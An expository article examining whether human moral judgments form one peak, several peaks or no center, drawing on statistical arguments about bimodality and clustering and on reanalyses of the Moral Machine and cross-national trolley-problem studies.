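# Is Human Moral Judgment Unimodal, Multimodal or Centerless?

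## Three shapes a distribution of moral judgment could have

Moral judgment is the evaluation of acts, rules, persons or outcomes as right or wrong, better or worse. People differ in these evaluations, within families and across continents, and psychologists, anthropologists and economists have spent decades measuring how. Most of this work is descriptive. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, separates the descriptive sense of "morality" (what people consider good or bad) from the normative sense (what actually is good or bad). It adds that researchers still poorly understand the dimensions along which moral judgment varies across cultures.

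Part of that puzzle is the shape of the variation. Judgments may peak around one typical view and thin out on either side. They may have several peaks with few people in between, in which case the average describes hardly anyone. Or they may have no natural middle. The shape matters to philosophers who appeal to common opinion and to engineers who train AI systems on many people's pooled preferences. It is easy to misread because the wording of a question, the unit of counting and the statistical method can each make peaks appear or disappear.

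### What researchers count as a moral judgment

*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts the moral judgments studied in psychology into four classes. Evaluations rate something as good or bad and can be about nearly anything, including accidents. Norm judgments concern what is permissible, required or forbidden, usually before anyone has acted. Wrongness judgments apply to intentional actions that broke a moral norm. Blame is directed at a person, and people who assign it consider what the person caused, whether she meant to, her reasons, and whether she could have prevented the outcome.

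These classes affect the shape of a distribution because some come in degrees and others mostly do not. In a corpus of a billion words of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases of degree ("how bad", "pretty bad") than in all-or-nothing use. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Asking whether an act is permissible will therefore tend to produce two clusters of answers, while asking how bad it is will produce a curve, perhaps from the same people.

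The classes can also yield different majorities on the same case. Malle and colleagues gave participants a trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several. Of those asked whether diverting it was permissible, 65 percent said yes. Of those asked whether it was morally wrong, 49 percent said yes, compared with the roughly 35 percent expected if "morally wrong" meant "not permissible". In some other studies that Malle reviews, people gave nearly the same ratings whether the word was "wrong", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". He suspects that the format hid the difference, because those studies used rating scales throughout and described actions already performed, but nobody has yet run the full comparison.

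A more radical doubt comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Researchers, argues Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, use one term for many different things. His main example is a long dispute about whether morality reaches beyond harm and justice. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel counted a judgment as moral if the person held that the act would be wrong in other places and times, and wrong even if an authority allowed it. By that test, four-year-olds already treat pushing a child off a swing differently from wearing pajamas to school. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, working in Chicago and in Bhubaneswar in India, used eight questions, among them whether the act was a sin and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt shortened and changed Shweder's list, then asked people in Brazil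 and Philadelphia about acts such as eating one's dead dog. Haidt concluded that Turiel's picture of morality was too narrow for much of the world. On Stich's reading he had not shown it, because he had not measured what Turiel measured. (Two later studies outside the West did use Turiel's test, Stich notes, and came out on Haidt's side.)

Letting respondents decide what counts as moral does not settle the definition. Stich cites an experiment in which Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues had participants sort issues into moral and nonmoral, after instructing them to call an issue moral if its rightness or wrongness was non-negotiable and objectively grounded. Seventy-two percent classified the death penalty as nonmoral, and 10 percent classified rape as nonmoral. Stich concludes that there is no such thing as moral judgment, only a variety of phenomena under one name. Even if that conclusion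 is too strong, two surveys that show different distributions of moral opinion may have measured different things.

### Peaks, levels and the trouble with yes or no

A distribution records how common each answer is. A *mode* is a local peak, an answer more common than those near it. A distribution is *unimodal* if it has one peak, however broad or lopsided, and *multimodal* if it has two or more (*bimodal* if exactly two). It is *centerless* if it has no natural middle, either because people's views do not gather around the average or because no option would beat every other in a majority vote.

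"Unimodal", "multimodal" and "centerless" describe the shape of a distribution, not how much people disagree. A unimodal distribution can include people who find each other's views abhorrent, as long as many others hold opinions in between. A distribution with two peaks can have both on the "wrong" side of a scale, one at "somewhat wrong" and the other at "extremely wrong".

A shape describes a distribution at one of three levels. The lowest level consists of people's answers to one question, such as how wrong it is to break a promise. The second is people's moral profiles, where a profile is one person's answers to many questions, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per question. The third is the averages of groups, usually countries, where each group is a single point and the differences among its members are lost.

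Many of the best-known moral surveys ask for a yes or a no, and this format cannot reveal a middle. If attitudes to euthanasia run along a continuum and most people are close to its center, slightly for or slightly against, a yes/no survey will produce a 50/50 split. Two opposed camps of equal size, with nobody between them, would produce the same result. If the point dividing yes from no moved one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) away from the center, the same single-peaked distribution would give 84 to 16, which looks like a large majority facing a small dissenting bloc. The percentages show where the dividing point falls relative to people's attitudes, but not how those attitudes are distributed. To find that out, a researcher needs a graded scale or many yes/no questions put to the same people.

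### How far apart two groups must stand

Two groups with different averages can combine into a distribution with only one peak. The heights of men and women are an example, although they are a standard classroom illustration of two peaks. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) used a national survey of Americans in their twenties, in which men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75 inches. If each sex follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and the two are mixed in equal numbers, the result has one peak, because the averages are 5.2 inches apart and two peaks would require a gap of about 6.1 inches.

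A mixture of two normal groups of equal size and equal spread has two peaks if and only if their means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. This is because a normal curve bends downward, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its mean and upward, like a bowl, further out. If the means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is more than one standard deviation from each. Both curves bend upward there, so their sum does too, and the midpoint is the bottom of a valley. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downward at the midpoint and their sum peaks there. The valley is barely visible when the means are just over 2 standard deviations apart. Schilling and colleagues calculate that the means must be about 3 standard deviations apart for the valley to be 36 percent lower than the peaks.

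Cross-cultural studies seldom report their results in this form. More often they give the share of variance that lies between groups, and the two can be connected. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for any division of people into groups it splits exactly:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between groups

The within-group part is the average of the groups' variances, weighted by group size. The between-group part is the average squared distance of the group means from the overall mean, weighted the same way. The *between-group share* is the between-group part divided by the total variance.

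If two groups of equal size are each normal with standard deviation 1, and their means lie a distance *d* apart, the variance within groups is 1. Each group mean lies *d*/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is *d*²/4. The between-group share of the total variance is therefore *d*²/(*d*² + 4).

| Distance between the means | Between-group share | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | one |
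| 1 | 20% | one |
| 1.5 | 36% | one |
| 2 | 50% | one (the limit) |
| 3 | 69% | two |
| 4 | 80% | two |

When the group means are 1 standard deviation apart, a fifth of the total variance lies between the groups. Many social scientists would call that a large group difference, but the population still has a single peak. A second peak appears only when the between-group share of variance exceeds 50 percent. In the height data, about 46 percent of the variance lies between the sexes.

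The 50 percent threshold is specific to this case. If one group has 30 percent of the people and the other 70, the means must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart for two peaks to appear, which puts the between-group share near 61 percent. The share can also be much lower. If 2 percent of the population is 5 standard deviations from everyone else, there is a distinct second peak, but the between-group share is only about a third. With many groups, the share can be very high without separate peaks. If a hundred equally large countries have averages spaced evenly from 0 to 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly 90 percent of the variance lies between countries, yet the combined distribution is one long plateau with no dips.

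The between-group share of variance also depends on which groups the researcher chose. If two moral camps make up the same proportions of every country, they add nothing to the variance between countries, however far apart their views are. A low between-country share is therefore good evidence that the peaks in the distribution do not correspond to countries, except perhaps for small outlying peaks. The distribution could still have peaks of another kind.

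### Why a peak at one level may be missing at another

By the same arithmetic, two moral camps could exist without showing up in any single question. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 1 standard deviation on each of nine questions, and answers within each group are independent of one another. Each question alone shows one peak, because two peaks require a gap of more than 2 standard deviations. But across all nine questions, the differences combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so the group centers are √9 = 3 standard deviations apart and the full profiles form two peaks.

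Conversely, a population can split in two on every question without forming two camps, because camps exist only if people's answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose that ten questions each split the population into two well-separated halves, and that a person's side on one question doesn't help predict her side on the others. A newspaper reporting the questions one by one would describe a society divided in two. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally common combinations of sides, so only about one person in a thousand shares any given combination, and no line would separate the population into two camps.

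Group averages can suggest clusters of people that don't exist or hide ones that do. Suppose fifty countries have an average of 0 and fifty have an average of 1, again with a standard deviation of 1 among the people in each. A chart of the country averages has two spikes with nothing between them, but a chart of all the people has a single hill, and four fifths of the variance is within countries. So clusters of countries, such as those in the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, do not by themselves establish clusters of people. If every country were instead split equally between the same two opposed camps, all the national averages would fall at the midpoint between the camps, a position no one holds.

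### Testing for more than one peak

Samples of real data are bumpy. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 male students at a Connecticut college, lined up by height, with two clear peaks. Each student had been measured in his stocking feet. In another class, where male students reported their own heights, there is a spike at exactly six feet. Respondents who favor round numbers or the end of a rating scale can create similar spikes in a moral survey.

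Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, offered a way to tell real peaks from noise. The test uses a curve showing the proportion of people at or below each answer. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest gap between the data's curve and the one-peaked curve that fits it most closely. The statistician compares the dip with those that arise by chance in samples from a flat distribution, which is the hardest one-peaked case to tell from several peaks. The null hypothesis is one peak (R Documentation, *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*), so a significant result indicates at least two.

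A non-significant result is much weaker evidence. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* simulated 31,000 data points from two equal normal groups. Such a distribution has two peaks once the means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, but the dip test typically became significant only at about 2.4. The test also handles only one dimension at a time, so it suits a single question or a summary score, not a whole profile. Coarse scales can instead cause false positives. When all answers fall on five values, the cumulative curve has steps, and in a large sample these alone can make the test reject a single peak.

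Some psychologists use a quicker index, the bimodality coefficient. For a large sample it is roughly (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. Values above 0.555, the figure for a flat distribution, count as a sign of two peaks. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister and colleagues (2013) constructed a lopsided dataset with one peak that scored as bimodal, and higher than a similar dataset with two real peaks. Moral ratings are often lopsided because nearly everyone condemns some acts, so the index is a poor guide on its own. Pfister and colleagues advise using it alongside the dip test and trusting the two mainly when they agree.

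### Why sorting methods find groups in a single cloud

Researchers who suspect that people fall into moral types usually use another family of methods. In a *mixture model*, they assume that the population consists of a certain number of groups, each with its own center and spread, and a computer finds the centers, spreads and group sizes that best fit the data. *Latent class* analysis does the same for yes/no and other categorical answers, estimating how large each class is and how likely its members are to give each answer. For example, a "protective" class might make up 30 percent of a sample, and its members might have a 90 percent chance of condemning any given harm. The researcher fits models with one class, two classes, three and so on, then chooses the number of classes using a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The procedure leaves many choices open, so *A systematic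 review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) compares actual practice with the guidelines.

A population can contain distinct latent classes without having a separate peak for each. If two groups' means differ by 1 standard deviation, a good model with enough data may recover both groups, but the population has a single mode. The standard latent class model can also find classes where none exist, because it assumes that answers within a class are unrelated to one another. Suppose there are no types, only a continuum from lenient to strict. Strict people will tend to condemn many things and lenient people few, so the answers correlate. A one-class model cannot accommodate that correlation, but a model with lenient, middling and strict classes can do so approximately, so it scores better in a model comparison.

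*Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* (Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) shows how strong a related effect can be with continuous scores. The researchers simulated 200 people from one homogeneous population, with eight scores that correlated modestly, at 0.30, and ran a mixture model a thousand times. It found two to four clusters every time. These spurious clusters usually differed only in whether they were low, middling or high on all eight scores. In further simulations, the methods mostly found the single group when the scores were nearly uncorrelated, and mixture models also worked with strong correlations if there were at least 250 people. Among 191 published studies that sorted people by cognitive or behavioral data, none concluded that there was a single group, and a third never tested that option. In 48 percent, the clusters had the same low-to-high pattern as the spurious ones.

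Simpler algorithms give even less protection. In k-means, a widely used method, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and the computer divides the points among that many centers whether or not there are gaps between them. The researcher must then test whether the groups are real. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, measured how often common methods get this right. Twenty people per group were enough if the group centers were about 4 standard deviations apart, or about 3 for methods that allow partial membership. Below that, adding more people hardly helped. With these methods, a survey of millions would therefore be hardly better than a modest one at showing that overlapping moral types exist.

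### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Taxometrics, a separate line of work, tests whether people differ by degree or fall into types. To guard against finding types where there are none, researchers now simulate one set of data from a continuum and another from two discrete types, match both to the real data in other respects, and check which the real data resemble more. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 taxometric findings, mostly about personality and mental disorders. Findings that favored a continuum outnumbered those that favored types by about five to one. Of the findings that used simulated comparison data, 17 percent favored types, compared with 58 percent of those that did not.

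This is a reason to expect continua in moral judgment as well, though an indirect one, since moral judgment was not among the 17 domains that Haslam and colleagues compared. In the nearest domain, religious fundamentalism, samples of young people from Egypt and Saudi Arabia seemed to divide into distinct categories instead of falling along a continuum, but both results came from a single article and no other group had replicated them. Worldwide studies of morality also run the risk that pooling distinct samples may create categories in the data. Haslam and colleagues found no clear sign that pooling had distorted the 317 findings they reviewed, but few of those studies combined populations as different as the ones that cross-cultural surveys of morality compare.

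## What the Moral Machine found about people and countries

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched the Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. The game produced one of the largest collections of moral choices from around the world. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, and sorted the countries into three "moral clusters". Whether these clusters are separate peaks in the world's moral opinion, as they first appear to be, depends on what each choice measures and how the researchers processed the choices before sorting the countries.

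### The dilemmas and the people who answered them

Each dilemma consists of two pictures. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group; in the other, it swerves and kills another. Visitors click on the outcome they think is better. Each group has one to five members drawn from twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Every death is certain, and visitors cannot choose "no preference".

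The dilemmas come in sessions of 13. One is completely random, and the other twelve cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and higher against lower social status. Three more factors vary at random throughout: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million possible dilemmas. The design is better for studying factors than for studying individual people, because someone who plays one session faces only two dilemmas about age and two about gender.

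The visitors were volunteers who had come across a viral website. In the supplement to their paper, Awad and colleagues report that most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, and that 70 percent were men. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that 463,675 people answered the site's optional survey on age, income, politics and religion, most of them under 30. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the census on age, gender, income and education, the strong preferences hardly changed. They did this only for the United States, and the correction assumes that people who play the game judge like people of the same age, gender, income and education who would never play it.

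### What an effect of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues measured how much each factor mattered using the *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the probability that visitors spared a group if it was the younger one, minus the probability that they spared it if it was the older one, averaged over everything else that varied. The effect was 0.49. The age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one, and visitors had to spare exactly one, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be about 0.745 and 0.255. This means visitors saved the younger group roughly three times out of four. An effect of 0 would mean an even split, and an effect of 1 would mean that everyone always chose the same side. The preference for letting the car stay on course had an effect of 0.06, which is a split of 53 percent to 47 percent.

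The size of an effect depends partly on the design. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas in which both groups were of the same kind, such as women against women. They left these out of the main results but noted that counting them equally would shrink the effects for five of the contrasts by about half.

The 74.5 percent figure is also a share of choices, not people, and very different populations could produce it. Every visitor might favor the young about three times in four and otherwise choose based on a red light or the car's lane. Or there might be two opposed camps, with three quarters of visitors always saving the young and one quarter always saving the old. Pairs of answers from the same person would help distinguish these cases. If everyone had the same 74.5 percent tendency and chose independently each time, about 38 percent of visitors would save the young in one of their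 two age dilemmas and the old in the other, whereas nobody would do so if there were two fixed camps. Awad and colleagues pooled the choices, so the effect of 0.49 fits both populations.

Among the 492,921 visitors who had filled in the survey, Awad and colleagues compared men with women, richer with poorer, more educated with less educated, and the top quarter with the bottom quarter on age, progressive politics and religiosity. In each comparison, both groups leaned the same way on all nine factors. For example, both men and women favored saving women, though women did so more strongly. When the researchers put all six characteristics into one statistical model, none shifted any preference by as much as 0.1. So the visitors did not split into progressives who save the young and conservatives who save the old. There could still be camps unrelated to these six characteristics.

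### How 130 countries became three clusters

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. They calculated the nine effects separately for each, which gave every country a list of nine numbers, or a point in nine-dimensional space. They then converted each number to a *z-score* by subtracting the average for that effect across countries and dividing by its standard deviation across countries. A z-score of 2 for age means that a country's preference for the young is two standard deviations above the average.

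Awad and colleagues grouped the countries using hierarchical clustering with Ward's method. The algorithm starts with 130 clusters of one country each. At every step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until one cluster contains every country. The mergers form a tree. Cutting it near the top gives a few large branches, and Awad and colleagues cut it into three.

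The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties. Compared with the other clusters, Eastern countries have a weaker preference for saving the young, while Southern countries have a stronger preference for saving women and the fit and a weaker one for saving humans over pets. The three clusters have similar preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people who cross legally.

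Language does not explain the pattern. Spain falls in the Western cluster next to Portugal, apart from Spanish-speaking Latin America. Awad and colleagues also found nearly the same clusters when they used only the answers of people who looked at the pictures without opening the written description.

### What the z-scores conceal

Subtracting the average hides the direction of a preference that countries share. Suppose one country has an age effect of 0.4, another has 0.6, and the average lies between them. People in the first country save the younger group 70 percent of the time, and people in the second 80 percent. But on a chart of z-scores, the two countries fall on opposite sides of zero, as if one favored the old and the other the young.

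The approximate ranges come from the axes of the supplement's plots, which show all 130 countries on each factor. The last column converts each effect into the percentage of choices for the favored side.

| Preference | Country effects, roughly | Choices for the favored side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
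| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

On the stronger preferences, then, countries differ in how large the majority is, and not in which side has it.

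Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences between countries count as much as large ones. Country effects span about 40 percentage points for sparing humans over pets but only about 9 for staying on course. After standardization the two spans are roughly equal, so a one-point difference on staying on course separates two countries about as much as a four-point difference on humans over pets. Researchers often standardize because the factor with the widest range would otherwise dominate the clusters. But the distances in the resulting tree no longer measure how much people in different countries disagree.

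Standardization can also magnify noise. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, but the clustering gave each country equal weight. Visitors made about 17 choices on average, so a country with 101 respondents supplies roughly 260 choices about age. Even if these choices are independent, the country's age effect has a margin of error of about ±0.1, while the whole range across countries is only about 0.2. Some small countries could be in their cluster by chance.

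The ranges in the table also limit how much of the variation in choices can come from differences between countries. If half of all choices about age came from countries where 70 percent save the young, and half from countries where 80 percent do, the variance between countries would be 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance of a yes/no answer with a 75 percent majority is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Differences between countries would therefore account for 1.3 percent of the variance, and any other mix of countries within that range would make the share about the same or lower. For humans against pets, which has the widest range, the limit is around 5 percent. The share would be higher for people's settled attitudes, because some of the variance in single choices comes from the same person answering similar dilemmas differently, but estimating how much higher would require data on individuals.

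### Did anyone test for three clusters?

Awad and colleagues checked their clusters against the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to a worldwide values survey. For this comparison, they cut the tree again, into nine clusters. *Purity*, the share of countries that belong to the most common cultural group in their cluster, was 0.59. Purity allows several clusters to match the same cultural group, so they also paired each cluster with a different group, using the pairing that matched the most countries. By this stricter measure, 54 percent of countries were in the cluster paired with their cultural group. A thousand random assignments of countries to clusters scored far lower on both measures.

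The comparison shows that Moral Machine answers carry cultural information, but not that there are gaps between clusters. If countries were spread evenly along a line from the most individualistic to the most collectivistic, Ward's method would still divide them into clusters, culturally similar countries would still tend to land in the same cluster, and the clusters would still match a cultural map better than chance. The comparison also tested nine clusters, not the well-known three.

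The supplement contains no test of three clusters against none. Awad and colleagues used two indices of how compact and well separated clusters are to choose among clustering methods. On one index, Ward's method beat two other ways of merging clusters but did worse than k-means. On the other, a different merging rule did best whenever there were fewer than ten clusters, including three. Neither comparison included the possibility that the countries don't form separate clusters. Toffalini and colleagues found the same omission in many published studies.

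Correlations in the supplement also suggest that the clusters are not tight. If a country's cluster largely determined its nine effects, many pairs of effects would be strongly correlated across countries, because they would all follow the same three-way division. Most of the correlations are weak. The largest, between saving more people and saving the young, is 0.65, and only two others reach 0.4, positive or negative. This is consistent with countries being broadly spread out with some cultural structure, though a formal test on the raw numbers could still show something else.

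### What people choose when equality is an option

The Moral Machine requires every visitor to favor someone. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this requirement affects people's answers. Their samples from the United States and Britain roughly matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, and 2,352 people remained after attention checks. Participants answered questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature of the people at risk. About half the participants, chosen at random, had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

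In the group with two options, 87.7 percent chose to save women. In the group with three, 97.9 percent chose to treat men and women equally. About 80 percent chose equal treatment for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In the two-option version, a large majority chose one option and about one in eight chose the other, which could easily be mistaken for two camps. When participants from the same populations were given three options, nearly everyone chose the one in between. The most likely explanation is that most people consider a victim's sex irrelevant or nearly so, and a slight leaning decides their answer when they have to pick. The Moral Machine offers some support for this. Gender competes there with other considerations, such as lanes and traffic signals, and even in the countries with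 the strongest preference, visitors saved women only about 65 percent of the time.

Participants might have chosen the third option merely because it was the only one without the word "kill". In a second experiment, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but for lawfulness, 53.1 percent now preferred to spare those who obeyed the law. In a third experiment, with 993 Americans, 89.9 percent preferred to allow a car on the road that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, rather than one that also considers age, gender and status.

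These experiments show that a forced choice can hide a preference for equality, but all of the participants lived in two rich Western countries, so we can't conclude that equality is the most common answer everywhere. The three options also leave out intermediate views, so someone who thinks a child's life should count for a little more than an old man's has to choose between equality and always saving the child.

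### Where users put the sliders

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the equality option and presented previously unpublished data. They pointed out that one could equally describe the option as killing children and old people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray made it less attractive in their second experiment, its share fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided based on other factors. If millions had done so, there would have been no age effect.

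The new data came from an optional page that visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas, with one slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider, for instance, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who valued both equally could leave it in the middle. Awad and colleagues plotted the final positions for 585,531 users. These positions are the Moral Machine's most direct evidence about individuals, because each user gave a graded answer for each factor.

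The distributions were lopsided on saving humans, saving more lives, saving the young and saving people who cross legally, and the most common answer on these four factors was not equality. The most common answer was equality on staying on course, pedestrians, fitness, gender and social status. Yet the same users had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

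The slider results match Bigman and Gray's on gender, fitness and status but not on age. The difference may be partly due to wording, since a slider lets people favor the young a little, while the three-option question makes them choose between equality and a fixed rule. Neither method shows people split into one large group for saving the old and another for saving the young, or into two such groups over men and women. On this evidence, opinion on most single factors has one main peak, either at equality or toward one end of the scale.

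The slider data are weakened by the sliders' starting positions. Each slider began at the site's rough estimate of the user's view, based on that user's choices in the dilemmas, rather than in the middle. More than 99 percent of users moved at least one slider, but fewer than 191,000, or about a third, moved the slider for one of the factors. Everyone else's answer on that factor is the site's estimate. An estimate from two forced choices about gender is crude, and it could create false peaks at the ends of the scale or pull people away from the middle. Awad and colleagues therefore made a second set of plots that counted, for each slider, only the users who had moved it, and these looked much the same. Even so, someone who moves a slider may stop short of where she would have put it unprompted. Some users had also just seen a summary comparing their choices with the average visitor's.

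The reply describes each distribution's lean and most common answer but gives no dip test or other count of peaks, so some factor could have a smaller second peak. The plots also show only one factor at a time. As the earlier example with nine questions illustrated, people can form separate camps when their answers are taken together, even if the answers to each question have a single peak.

### Reanalyses of individual choices

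A recent analysis of the public data reports several peaks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) mainly studies AI language models, but includes human answers from the Moral Machine for comparison. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each character a score. The probability of choosing one character over another depends on the difference between their scores, so the scores imply a single ranking from most to least protected. Chawla and colleagues allowed for a mixture of several rankings, each with its own weight.

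The mixture for the human data had three components. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, represents a preference for protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second, with 26 percent, represents a preference for protecting doctors, executives and the law-abiding at the expense of children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15 percent. Chawla and colleagues conclude that human preferences are clearly multimodal and that this is hidden when they are aggregated.

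The weights, however, are shares of comparisons rather than of people, because the model draws one of the rankings afresh for each comparison. They would fit a population in which 26 percent of people always protect high-status characters, but also one in which everyone does so about a quarter of the time, perhaps when tired or when a character's icon is hard to make out. The supplement to the original paper has some evidence that misreading mattered, since the effects were larger among people who had opened the written description. A mixture can also be useful for prediction without having separate peaks, for the reasons given in the previous section.

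The language model results are a further reason for caution. Chawla and colleagues applied the same method to factual questions, such as which of two American cities has more inhabitants, and four of the seven models again had several components. These components can hardly reflect rival value systems, because the questions are factual. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to persistent errors about particular items, and they acknowledge that their method cannot separate a true mixture from errors that are correlated across comparisons. They also have not yet validated the components independently. The result for humans is a good reason to look for a minority that protects status, but it cannot yet be used to estimate the size of that minority.

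To count the separate clusters of moral views, a researcher would need many answers from each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) keeps only respondents who gave between 100 and 500 answers. At 100 answers, a person has faced about 15 dilemmas on age, which is enough for a rough estimate of their leaning. But giving 100 answers takes at least eight sessions, and people who play that much are unusual even among the site's visitors. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of moral weights to each country and treats countries as voters to try out voting rules, so it leaves out differences among people within a country. There seems to be no published test of whether the profiles of frequent players form separate clusters or a single cloud.

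### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine site also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In *Switch*, a man can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In *Loop*, he can also divert it toward one worker, but here that worker's body stops the trolley from reaching the five. In *Footbridge*, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path.

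*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 70,000 people who had responded to all three dilemmas, in countries with at least 200 such respondents. In every one of the 42 countries, more people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81 percent for Switch, 72 percent for Loop and 51 percent for Footbridge. Support varied considerably between countries, most of all in Footbridge. The sample was biased in the same way as the main experiment's, and the researchers estimated that a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

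The ordering compares the percentages of people in each country who accept each sacrifice, and it need not describe how a typical person judges the cases. Suppose everyone ranks the three cases the same way and people differ only in how much they will tolerate. The averages then imply that 51 percent accept all three sacrifices, 21 percent accept only Switch and Loop, 9 percent accept only Switch and 19 percent accept none. So 70 percent would give the same answer to all three cases, and the ordering would come from the other 30 percent. The ordering could also hold in every country even if a few people in each had the opposite ranking.

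The near-even split on Footbridge is just as open to interpretation, like the 50/50 split on euthanasia in the earlier example.

Awad and colleagues found that willingness to sacrifice one person for five varies among countries within both East and West, as well as between the two regions. Earlier research had often compared the United States with China or Japan and found that Americans were more willing to make this sacrifice. Awad and colleagues found the same difference, but the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Comparing them therefore exaggerates the difference between the regions. Other Asian countries differ widely from one another.

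### Countries are not independent data points

Awad and colleagues also found a cultural trait that might explain the differences in level. This was *relational mobility*, the ease with which people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. In the 23 countries with data, it correlated with willingness to sacrifice in all three cases, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. They proposed that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which hurts that person more where friends are hard to replace.

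Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalyzed the data with a different statistical model and included countries with fewer than 200 participants. In their analysis, relational mobility predicted answers only to Footbridge. In *Reply to Claessens et al*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this could be right, because all the experiments in which a sacrifice damaged someone's reputation had used Footbridge or similar cases. If it is right, the differences between countries in Switch and Loop would remain unexplained.

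Nearly all such comparisons have a more general problem, which is that neighboring countries share languages, religions, ancestors and laws, so their answers are not independent evidence. If twenty former colonies of one empire resemble each other, a correlation may count a single historical event twenty times. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* reanalyzed 12 published correlations between countries and found that half of them disappeared under stricter controls for geographic or cultural closeness. The Moral Machine data have this problem too. The supplement shows that the further a country's population is from that of the United States in ancestry, the more its answers tend to differ from American ones, with a correlation of 0.58.

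Each country or territory is one point on the chart, so the density of the three clusters may reflect where borders were drawn. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and several French overseas territories are separate points among the 130, and each counts as much as India or China. Latin America is likely to form a cluster because it is divided into many states. If it were a single country, it would be one point, even though its people's views would be the same.

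### The 45-country study and its nine-point scale

In a separate project, Bago and colleagues repeated the trolley experiments with laboratories in 45 countries on every inhabited continent, rather than relying on visitors to a website (*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, 2022). The project collected data from 27,502 people, according to a University of Waikato notice, *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022). Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

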